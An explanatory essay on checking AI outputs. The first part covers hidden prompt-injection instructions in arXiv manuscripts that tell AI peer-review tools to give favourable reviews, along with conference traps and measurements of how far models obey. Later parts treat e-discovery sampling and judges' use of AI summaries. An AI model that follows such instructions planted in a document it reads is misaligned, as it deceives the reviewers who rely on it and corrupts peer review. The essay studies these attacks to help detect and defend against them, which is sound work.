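In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 papers contained hidden text asking AI tools for favourable reviews. All were on arXiv, a public server for papers not yet peer reviewed. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 by searching for typical phrases on 7 July. The journal *Nature* also counted 18, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review*. *Nature* reported authors at 44 institutions in 11 countries, while Nikkei reported only 14 institutions in eight countries, probably because it counted only the lead authors' institutions.

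The real number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses other wording, and authors could put hidden instructions in the confidential copy they send to a conference but leave them out of the public one. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers.

Ten of Lin's 18 papers contained instructions to give a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a plan for the whole review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. A review that followed the plan would look balanced because it would include criticism.

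Authors disagreed about whether hiding instructions was wrong. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and promised to withdraw the paper from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A co-author at Japan's Waseda University called it "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, describes the frustration behind this defence. One author received an apparently AI-written review and asked follow-up questions. The reviewer didn't reply and then recommended rejection, although the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance.

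Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the author. For example, a hidden instruction to review a different paper would expose a careless peer reviewer without raising anyone's score. All 18 papers instead contained instructions that would help their authors. Lin still calls this a questionable research practice rather than misconduct, partly because the near-identical wording suggests that authors copied it from one another.

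ICML's *Publication Ethics* is stricter, calling hidden instructions misconduct even where peer reviewers aren't allowed to use AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the other person isn't allowed to accept it. The organisers found a handful of cases among the papers they had accepted for 2025. With the conference about a week away, they considered rejection too severe and reported the authors to ICML's board instead. Two other conferences, ICLR and AISTATS, also treated hidden instructions as misconduct in 2026.

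### Traps set by conferences

ICML allows hidden text if it is used only to detect AI use, and in 2026 its organisers put some in every submission. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction for an LLM to include both in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs (170,000² / 2), so a person would almost never write the right one by chance. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They also rejected 497 papers that these people had submitted. The method mostly catches reviewers who upload the paper to an LLM and paste its answer unchanged.

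NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, set a similar trap in 2026. One of its peer reviewers, the computer scientist Sören Auer, saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), he blamed the authors and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second paper. Hidden text alone therefore does not show who added it.

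### Why a model may obey a document

When a peer reviewer uploads a paper to an AI model and asks for a review, the model receives the paper's text and the request as one sequence of tokens. The model is trained to follow instructions, so a sentence in the paper that reads like an instruction can have the same effect as one from the user. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. Job applicants had already tried it on software that screens CVs, and Nikkei warns that it can also distort summaries of websites. Developers can mark the document as material to analyse and train the model to obey only the user, but the model may still follow instructions in the document, though less often.

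Hidden instructions can affect a review only if they reach the model. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that tools which extracted text directly from a PDF kept the hidden text, while tools that read an image of the page lost it. At the time, ChatGPT received the hidden text and Google's Gemini app did not.

For hidden instructions to work, a peer reviewer also has to use AI. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. If each review independently had a 15.8% chance of being AI-assisted, a paper with three reviews would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.842³) of receiving at least one AI-assisted review. The chance that a model read the hidden text would be lower, because some reviewers use AI only to polish their own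 writing.

### Effects on AI reviews

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, hid a list of favourable points in papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Hiding the list raised the share of these points that appeared in the AI reviews from 3% to 92%. The share of the AI's points that human peer reviewers had also made fell from 53% to 16%. Another model estimated a score from the text of each review, and the average rose from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10, from borderline to a clear acceptance.

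Scores had less room to rise in Keuper's test of 1,000 ICLR papers, because Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured accepting 94% of them without any added instruction. Only 43% of human ratings were favourable. A favourable instruction raised the model's acceptance rate to 100%, and an unfavourable one cut it to zero. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a similar problem in a small test on two rejected papers, using instructions like those found in arXiv papers. The LLM mentioned weaknesses despite being told not to, and its review would have been positive without the instruction.

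Keuper also compared the AI's summaries of the papers with those in human reviews. The added instructions hardly changed how similar the summaries were, but they changed the verdict much more. A peer reviewer who checked only whether the summary described the paper correctly would probably have found nothing wrong. Explicitly asking for critical comments may offer some protection, since hidden instructions had no effect in Lin's informal test when the user did this.

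Some newer models are much harder to manipulate. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 conference papers, with one hidden instruction in each. The table shows five of the models. For each model, the last two columns cover only the papers it scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction.

| Model | Papers scored below 8 | Of these, score rose | Of these, score reached 8 |
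|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 52% | 68% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 78% | 10% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 29% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 94% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 30% | 77% | 66% |

The newest model in the table was among the easiest to manipulate, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance. The last column makes the models look more different than they are, because Gemini 3 Flash gave most papers at least an 8 even without the hidden text. The hidden text raised about 19% of all papers to that level with Gemini 3 Flash (0.29 × 66%) and about 2% with GPT-5.4. Ordinary variation between runs may also explain some of the increases for the resistant models. Most of these models are small and cheap, and companies have since released stronger ones.

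ICML's organisers found that most leading models followed their hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. This is consistent with the low rates for GPT-5.4, because a model may follow an instruction to insert a harmless phrase but not one to change its verdict.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used 50 rejected papers to test four complete review systems built on older models. Hidden text raised the average estimated score in all four, by 0.70 to 2.42 points out of 10. The system with the smallest rise received images of the pages as well as the text. In eight cases it detected text that was missing from the images, and treated most of these as serious ethical violations.

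Those eight cases make the system look more resistant than it was. Suppose their scores fell from the average of 7.3 to 2. For the overall average to rise by 0.70, the other 42 papers must have gained

(50 × 0.70 + 8 × 5.3) / 42 ≈ 1.8 points each.

### Comparing the file with the page

Even peer reviewers who read the paper carefully would miss the instruction, because it is not visible on the page. Selecting the text with a cursor can reveal hidden passages, as a recording in Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows, but this does not work for all of them.

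A more reliable check compares the text a machine extracts with the page as displayed. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a tool that does this. It extracts the text from the file, then makes an image of each page and uses optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, to find out what a person could see. The words that appear only in the extracted text are the suspects:

hidden words = extracted words − displayed words.

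The tool then checks whether the text that OCR missed resembles instructions to an LLM. This step is needed because OCR can miss faint print, and because some files contain hidden text for innocent reasons, such as image descriptions for blind readers. Lin recommends that journals scan papers at submission, which would spare each peer reviewer the work. A peer reviewer without such a tool could give the LLM only images of the pages, which should remove any hidden text but would not reveal whether there was any.

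To check whether the hidden instruction changed the review, which the scan cannot show, the peer reviewer can have the same model review the original and a copy with only the hidden text removed. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), an AI's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points across repeated reviews. With that much variation, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of at most 0.28 × √2 ≈ 0.4, so a gap of more than 0.8 would rarely be due to chance. If the model is less consistent, the reviewer would need to run each version several times. The comparison should include the listed weaknesses and the score, since Keuper's results suggest that the summary may hardly change.

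### Emphasis in plain sight

Authors can also influence an AI review without hidden instructions. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites earlier work on authors who present minor weaknesses in their limitations sections while avoiding deeper flaws. AI reviews are vulnerable to this tactic. Ye and colleagues found them 4.5 times more consistent than human reviews with the limitations that authors disclose. An AI review of one paper about training LLMs listed the same four weaknesses that the paper disclosed: it relied on a single main benchmark, left out the largest models, used fixed settings and could not explain why its method worked.

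The figure of 4.5 does not prove that the tactic works, because a disclosed weakness can be serious and human peer reviewers may see no point in repeating what the author has already admitted. The comparison also does not show that disclosed limitations displaced worse ones. But the hospital example illustrates the risk. Suppose the report's limitations section covers a low survey response rate and unclear signs in the car park, while longer ambulance journeys appear only in an appendix. A summary that repeated only the first two points would look balanced, and the reader would have less reason to look for others than if the summary had contained no criticism.

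*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* tested the effect of presentation more directly. It left papers' methods, data and results unchanged but repeatedly rewrote the surrounding text in response to AI reviews. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and the reviews echoed the papers' claims about their own importance. According to Wang and colleagues, criticisms of unchanged weaknesses sometimes softened or disappeared. Few authors would optimise a paper this thoroughly. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by 0.45 points.

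Better writing can deserve a better score, and *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) acknowledges that any evaluation depends on how authors present their evidence. But this is a weaker defence of AI reviewers if their scores don't also respond to changes in the science. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 391 edits that broke the support for a paper's conclusions and 540 that did not affect its soundness. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. Better-designed systems notice some faults. The best one that Teo and colleagues tested found more than 70% of the contradictions they had planted in papers' main claims, but at most 26% of the real errors in a set of withdrawn papers.

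Scans for hidden text cannot find strategic emphasis, because every word is visible and may be true. Intent is also hard to prove, since an honest author may misjudge which limitations matter. A reviewer can still find out where the listed weaknesses came from. The system in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* labels each limitation by its origin, for example as stated by the author or inferred by the AI. If every weakness in a summary came from the author, the reviewer knows the AI added no criticism of its own.

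The reviewer can learn more by deleting the limitations section from a copy of the hospital report and asking the AI several times for the main weaknesses of each version. If the ambulance journeys appear mostly in the answers about the shortened copy, the limitations section was probably drawing attention away from them. The test works only if the AI can find the problem in the rest of the report. If the author left it out altogether, the reviewer needs other records. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to code, logs and records of the program's steps raised the accuracy of research audits from 55% to 82%, because some errors were hard to see in the paper alone.

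## Legal document review and the sampling of what was left out

In a large US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents in its files, a process called *discovery*. A company may hold millions of emails, so it uses software to pick the relevant ones, and the other side never sees the rest. The other side's lawyers receive whole documents rather than summaries, but like someone reading a summary without its source, they can't learn what is missing by reading what they were given. Their usual remedy is to have someone read a random sample of the discarded documents.

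### Three thousand documents, judged blind

Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018) set out an unusually detailed version of this check in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, a case about claims that US chicken producers had conspired to raise prices. Under the order, a party that believes it has found nearly all its documents covered by the other side's requests must divide the collection into piles and draw a random sample from each.

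| Pile | Contents | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | Documents the review identified as relevant | 500 |
| Rejected | Documents a person read and marked irrelevant | 500 |
| Unreviewed | Documents the software excluded, so nobody read them | 2,000 |

A party that used no software has no unreviewed pile and samples 2,500 rejected documents instead.

The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of which pile each came from and how anyone had marked it. A lawyer who knows the case judges each one afresh. Someone who knew that the software had excluded a document might agree with it, much as people in the CSIRO experiment accepted wrong answers that came with an AI's explanation. Mixing in the selected documents may also help by making relevant ones much more common. If only 1% of the unreviewed documents are relevant, a lawyer reading nothing else might stop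 expecting to find any.

Afterwards, the other side receives a table of all 3,000 judgements and a copy of every relevant document the review missed, apart from confidential exchanges with lawyers. If the review missed many documents and they are more than duplicates or marginal items, it continues, and the party may have to repeat the test. Maura Grossman, the special master the court appointed to supervise this work, settles disagreements.

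The party chooses the lawyer who judges the sample, so the check is blind but not independent. That lawyer may have worked on the original review and could recognise some documents. The procedure in the order also depends on the collection being complete. If a search by keyword or date had already removed an email, it is in none of the piles and no sample can include it. A summary has the same weakness when the software drops footnotes before the model receives the text.

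### Estimating what the review missed

Lawyers call the discarded documents the *null set*, and the share of them that are in fact relevant is the *elusion* rate. The court in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* took both definitions from a glossary that Grossman wrote with Gordon Cormack. Suppose the software discarded a million documents, and 20 of the 2,000 in the sample turn out to be relevant. The elusion rate is about 1%, so the review missed about 10,000 relevant documents:

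1,000,000 × 20 / 2,000 = 10,000.

Suppose the selected pile has 125,000 documents, and the lawyer agrees that 400 of the 500 in its sample are relevant. That makes 100,000 relevant documents found. *Recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is then

100,000 / (100,000 + 10,000) ≈ 91%.

Gilbert's formula also counts relevant documents that human reviewers wrongly rejected. If they rejected 50,000 documents and 25 in a sample of 500 are relevant, they missed another 2,500, and recall falls to 89%. The calculation weights each group by its size because one relevant document in the unreviewed sample represents 500 like it, while one in the rejected sample represents 100.

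With only 20 relevant documents found in the sample, the estimate is imprecise. Chance could easily have produced that number if the true number of missed documents were anywhere from about 6,000 to 15,000, so the 91% could be as low as 87% or as high as 94%. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors of judgement. If the lawyer wrongly marked just 1% of the irrelevant documents in the unreviewed sample as relevant, the estimate of missed documents would double.

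According to the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important. A review could find 95% of the relevant emails and still miss the few that prove the case.

### When an LLM makes the selection

Older review software learned from examples that lawyers had marked, but an LLM can work from a written description of what is relevant alone. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used an LLM tool called Relativity aiR to make the final decision on each of 204,444 documents, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on 30 June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity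 aiR workflow as TAR*. LinkedIn had disclosed that it was using such software, as the parties' agreed rules required, and courts dislike "discovery on discovery" unless a party can point to a specific deficiency in what it received.

There is a case for this, because disputes about method can take over a lawsuit and LinkedIn's lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) argues that the sampling and validation around the tool did more than the tool itself to make its use defensible. But only LinkedIn can measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery points out, and a well-hidden omission leaves the plaintiffs no specific deficiency to point to. They have to look for indirect signs, such as an email thread with no replies or an employee whose files contain suspiciously little.

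A week later, the parties in another Californian case, *James v. Cerebras*, agreed to much more openness. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that each side must disclose the model and its version, all prompts, any later change to them within three business days, and the types of file that the AI cannot read. A party must also sample the documents the AI rejected, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. For a large pile, the standard formula gives

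1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 documents.

Under the order quoted in Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, the elusion rate "shall not exceed 3%". The share of relevant documents that a review can miss under this limit depends on how many there are. At 3%, a review that discards a million documents misses 30,000 relevant ones. If it found 100,000 relevant documents, its recall is 77%, within the range given in the chicken order as consistent with a good review. If it found only 10,000, it still meets the limit with a recall of 25%.

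Courts can also let the receiving side check for itself. In a June 2025 order in litigation against Uber, described in JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, the plaintiffs' lawyers decided which of their clients' social media posts were relevant. The court allowed Uber to review samples of the activity, learn which items the lawyers had marked relevant, and dispute their decisions. The same arrangement would work if an LLM made the relevance decisions. Unlike the chicken order, it doesn't rely on the producing party's own expert, but it does show an opponent some private material that turns out to be irrelevant.

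### Which side the missing documents favour

A review with 91% recall misses 9% of the relevant documents, and those could mostly favour one side. The chicken order does not require the expert to record which side each missed document helps, though doing so would add little work. The expert might find, for example, that 16 of the 20 missed documents help the plaintiffs and four help the defendants.

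If the relevant documents as a whole are evenly split and the software ignores which side they help, each missed document is like a coin toss. The chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, is the number of ways to get 16 or more heads out of 20, doubled and divided by the number of possible sequences:

2 × (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation. A split of 14 to 6 would arise about 12% of the time and prove little.

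As with the asylum transcripts, the missed documents have to be compared with the true split in the file, which may be far from even. If 80% of the relevant documents help the plaintiffs, finding that 16 of 20 missed documents do so is no evidence of slant. An even split of ten and ten would look fair but be suspicious, because if documents were missed at random, ten or fewer of the 20 would help the plaintiffs only about 0.3% of the time.

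The documents that got through cannot supply the true split by themselves, because a slanted selection has already altered their balance. The expert can estimate it from the blind sample. Say that 188 of the 400 relevant documents in the selected sample help the plaintiffs and 212 help the defendants. Each of these stands for 250 documents, and each missed one stands for 500. Leaving aside the ones that people rejected, this gives

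plaintiffs: 188 × 250 + 16 × 500 = 55,000

defendants: 212 × 250 + 4 × 500 = 55,000.

The selection favors one side, although the file is evenly split. The even split is also an estimate, but the conclusion holds even if it is somewhat off. If 55% of the file actually favored the plaintiffs, 16 or more of the 20 missed documents would help them by chance only about 2% of the time.

In this example the selection is 53% favourable to the defendants, a slant of three percentage points. High recall limits how far omissions can shift the balance. Even if all 10,000 missed documents had helped the plaintiffs, the slant would have been only five points. This measure counts every document equally, but a few of the missing ones may matter more than all the rest.

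A lopsided result also doesn't show intent. The plaintiffs' best evidence might be in spreadsheets the tool reads badly, which is one reason to want the list of unreadable file types that the Cerebras parties agreed to exchange.

Detecting a subtle slant with this test takes a lot of reading. If the relevant documents the software omitted split 60 to 40 between the two sides, in a file that is evenly split, a reviewer would need about 190 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant. At an elusion rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, the reviewer would have to judge about 19,000 discarded documents to find that many.

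### Sampling the passages a summary omits

The same method can test a summarising tool, with passages in place of documents. Suppose a council has used one tool to summarise 100 reports like the one on the hospital merger, and has kept the originals. It could proceed like this:

1. Divide each report into passages, and separate those whose content appears in the summary from those whose content does not.
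2. Draw 20 omitted and five included passages at random from each report, which makes 2,500 in all.
3. Mix them, hide which are which, and ask someone who understands the decisions to mark each passage as relevant or not, and as favourable, unfavourable or neutral.
4. Reveal the origins and compare the omitted passages with the estimated balance of the full reports.

If 200 of the 2,000 omitted passages are relevant and take a side, and 120 of those are objections, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time in evenly balanced reports. The test can detect a much milder lean here than in the lawsuit, because summaries leave out far more relevant material than a good document review does.

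For the same reason, low recall is a fault in discovery but not in a summary. The hospital summary reports eight of twenty findings, a recall of 40%, and so would a balanced summary of the same length. But low recall leaves much more room for slant, which allowed the hospital summary to be 25 points off balance.

Passages from the same report are not independent, so the 0.6% figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. A report with a long chapter on ambulance journeys might contribute a dozen objections that the tool dropped for a single reason. It would be safer to count reports instead of passages, by finding how many of the 100 have a higher share of objections in their omitted passages than in the full report.

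Blind judging matters most when deciding which side a passage favours. Closing one of two reception desks saves money but lengthens queues, and a judge who knew that the summary had omitted this might be tempted to call it an objection. Blind judging also reduces the effect of a judge's own opinions. A judge who is quick to see objections will see them in both the included and the omitted passages, which distorts the comparison between the two less than it distorts the raw counts. Two people should mark the passages separately, and the council should report how often they disagree.

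Someone has to open the sources to do any of this. Judging 2,500 passages at half a minute each takes one person about 21 hours, not counting the time needed to match the passages to the summaries first. The organisation that buys the tool can reasonably take this on, but a reviewer with an hour for thirty summaries can't. The Home Office's specialists already did much of this reading when they checked 203 asylum summaries.

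### The single omission that decides the case

Random samples are good at finding common faults and bad at finding rare ones. If a share *p* of items has a fault, a randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of items with the fault | 20 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 2,000 checks |
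|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 18% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they open a faulty item. If they recognise it only half the time, *p* is effectively halved, and the chance that 300 checks will find a fault present in 1% of items falls from 95% to 78%.

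If one memo among the million discarded documents records an agreement to fix prices, a sample of 2,000 has a 0.2% chance of including it. The review could pass every test in the chicken order, with high recall and an even balance among the missed documents, and still have discarded the most important document in the case. Leaving out the asylum applicant's explanation of why he gave two different years for his arrest is similar, because the explanation may be a single answer in a 50-page transcript.

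Finding something like that takes a targeted search by someone who knows what would change the decision. A lawyer might search the discarded emails for messages between rival companies' sales directors in the month before prices rose. A caseworker could look up every point the summary presents as a contradiction. Such searches find only what somebody thought to look for. They also can't measure how often a tool goes wrong, so reviewers still need a random sample.

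### Judges who still have the record

A judge who reads an AI summary of a case is much better placed to check it than the lawyers in *Schulte*, because the judge has the full record. On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, published new guidelines that sort judges' uses of AI into three categories. According to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026), judges may use AI for summaries that they then verify, and for timelines of undisputed facts. Using it to find inconsistencies in the evidence is considered high-risk, and judges must independently verify the results. They may not use it to decide questions of fact or to assess a witness's credibility. The guidelines will probably have some influence, since 11 courts told Canadian Lawyer that the council's guidance shapes how their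 judges approach generative AI.

Checking a summary's sentences against the transcript may not reveal what the summary left out. Suppose a witness testifies that the traffic light was red, then admits under cross-examination that she isn't sure. A summary might report only that she said the light was red. A judge who looks up that statement will find it in the transcript and may consider the summary verified. But omitting her second answer hides the inconsistency and makes her seem more credible. A permitted use of AI can therefore affect the assessment of credibility, which the guidelines reserve for the judge.

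Judges can check a summary against both sides' written arguments, which most reviewers don't have. The lawyers on each side have every reason to list the facts that favour their client, so the two sets of arguments together serve as a checklist of what a fair summary should contain. The driver's lawyer, for example, will certainly mention the cross-examination. This check works less well when one side has no lawyer, and a slanted summary could do the most harm in those cases.

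The parties will usually not know that a summary exists. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that individual judges don't normally have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't disclose a law clerk's help. But courts as institutions should be ready to explain how they evaluated the systems they use. A court could test a tool on closed cases by taking judgments written without AI, listing the passages of evidence that the judge relied on or rejected, having the tool summarise the same record, and comparing how often it omits passages that helped each side. The judgments would be an imperfect substitute for the expert, because a judge may say more about the evidence that supports the result.

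Quebec's courts adopted stricter guidelines in September 2026. The guidelines forbid judges to use AI to analyse facts or assess evidence but let them use it to find information in specified sources, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. A judge who uses AI only to find passages still reads a witness's own words, including any doubts the witness expressed nearby. The search may still miss the cross-examination, and a court would have to sample the passages the tool did not return to learn how often that happens.
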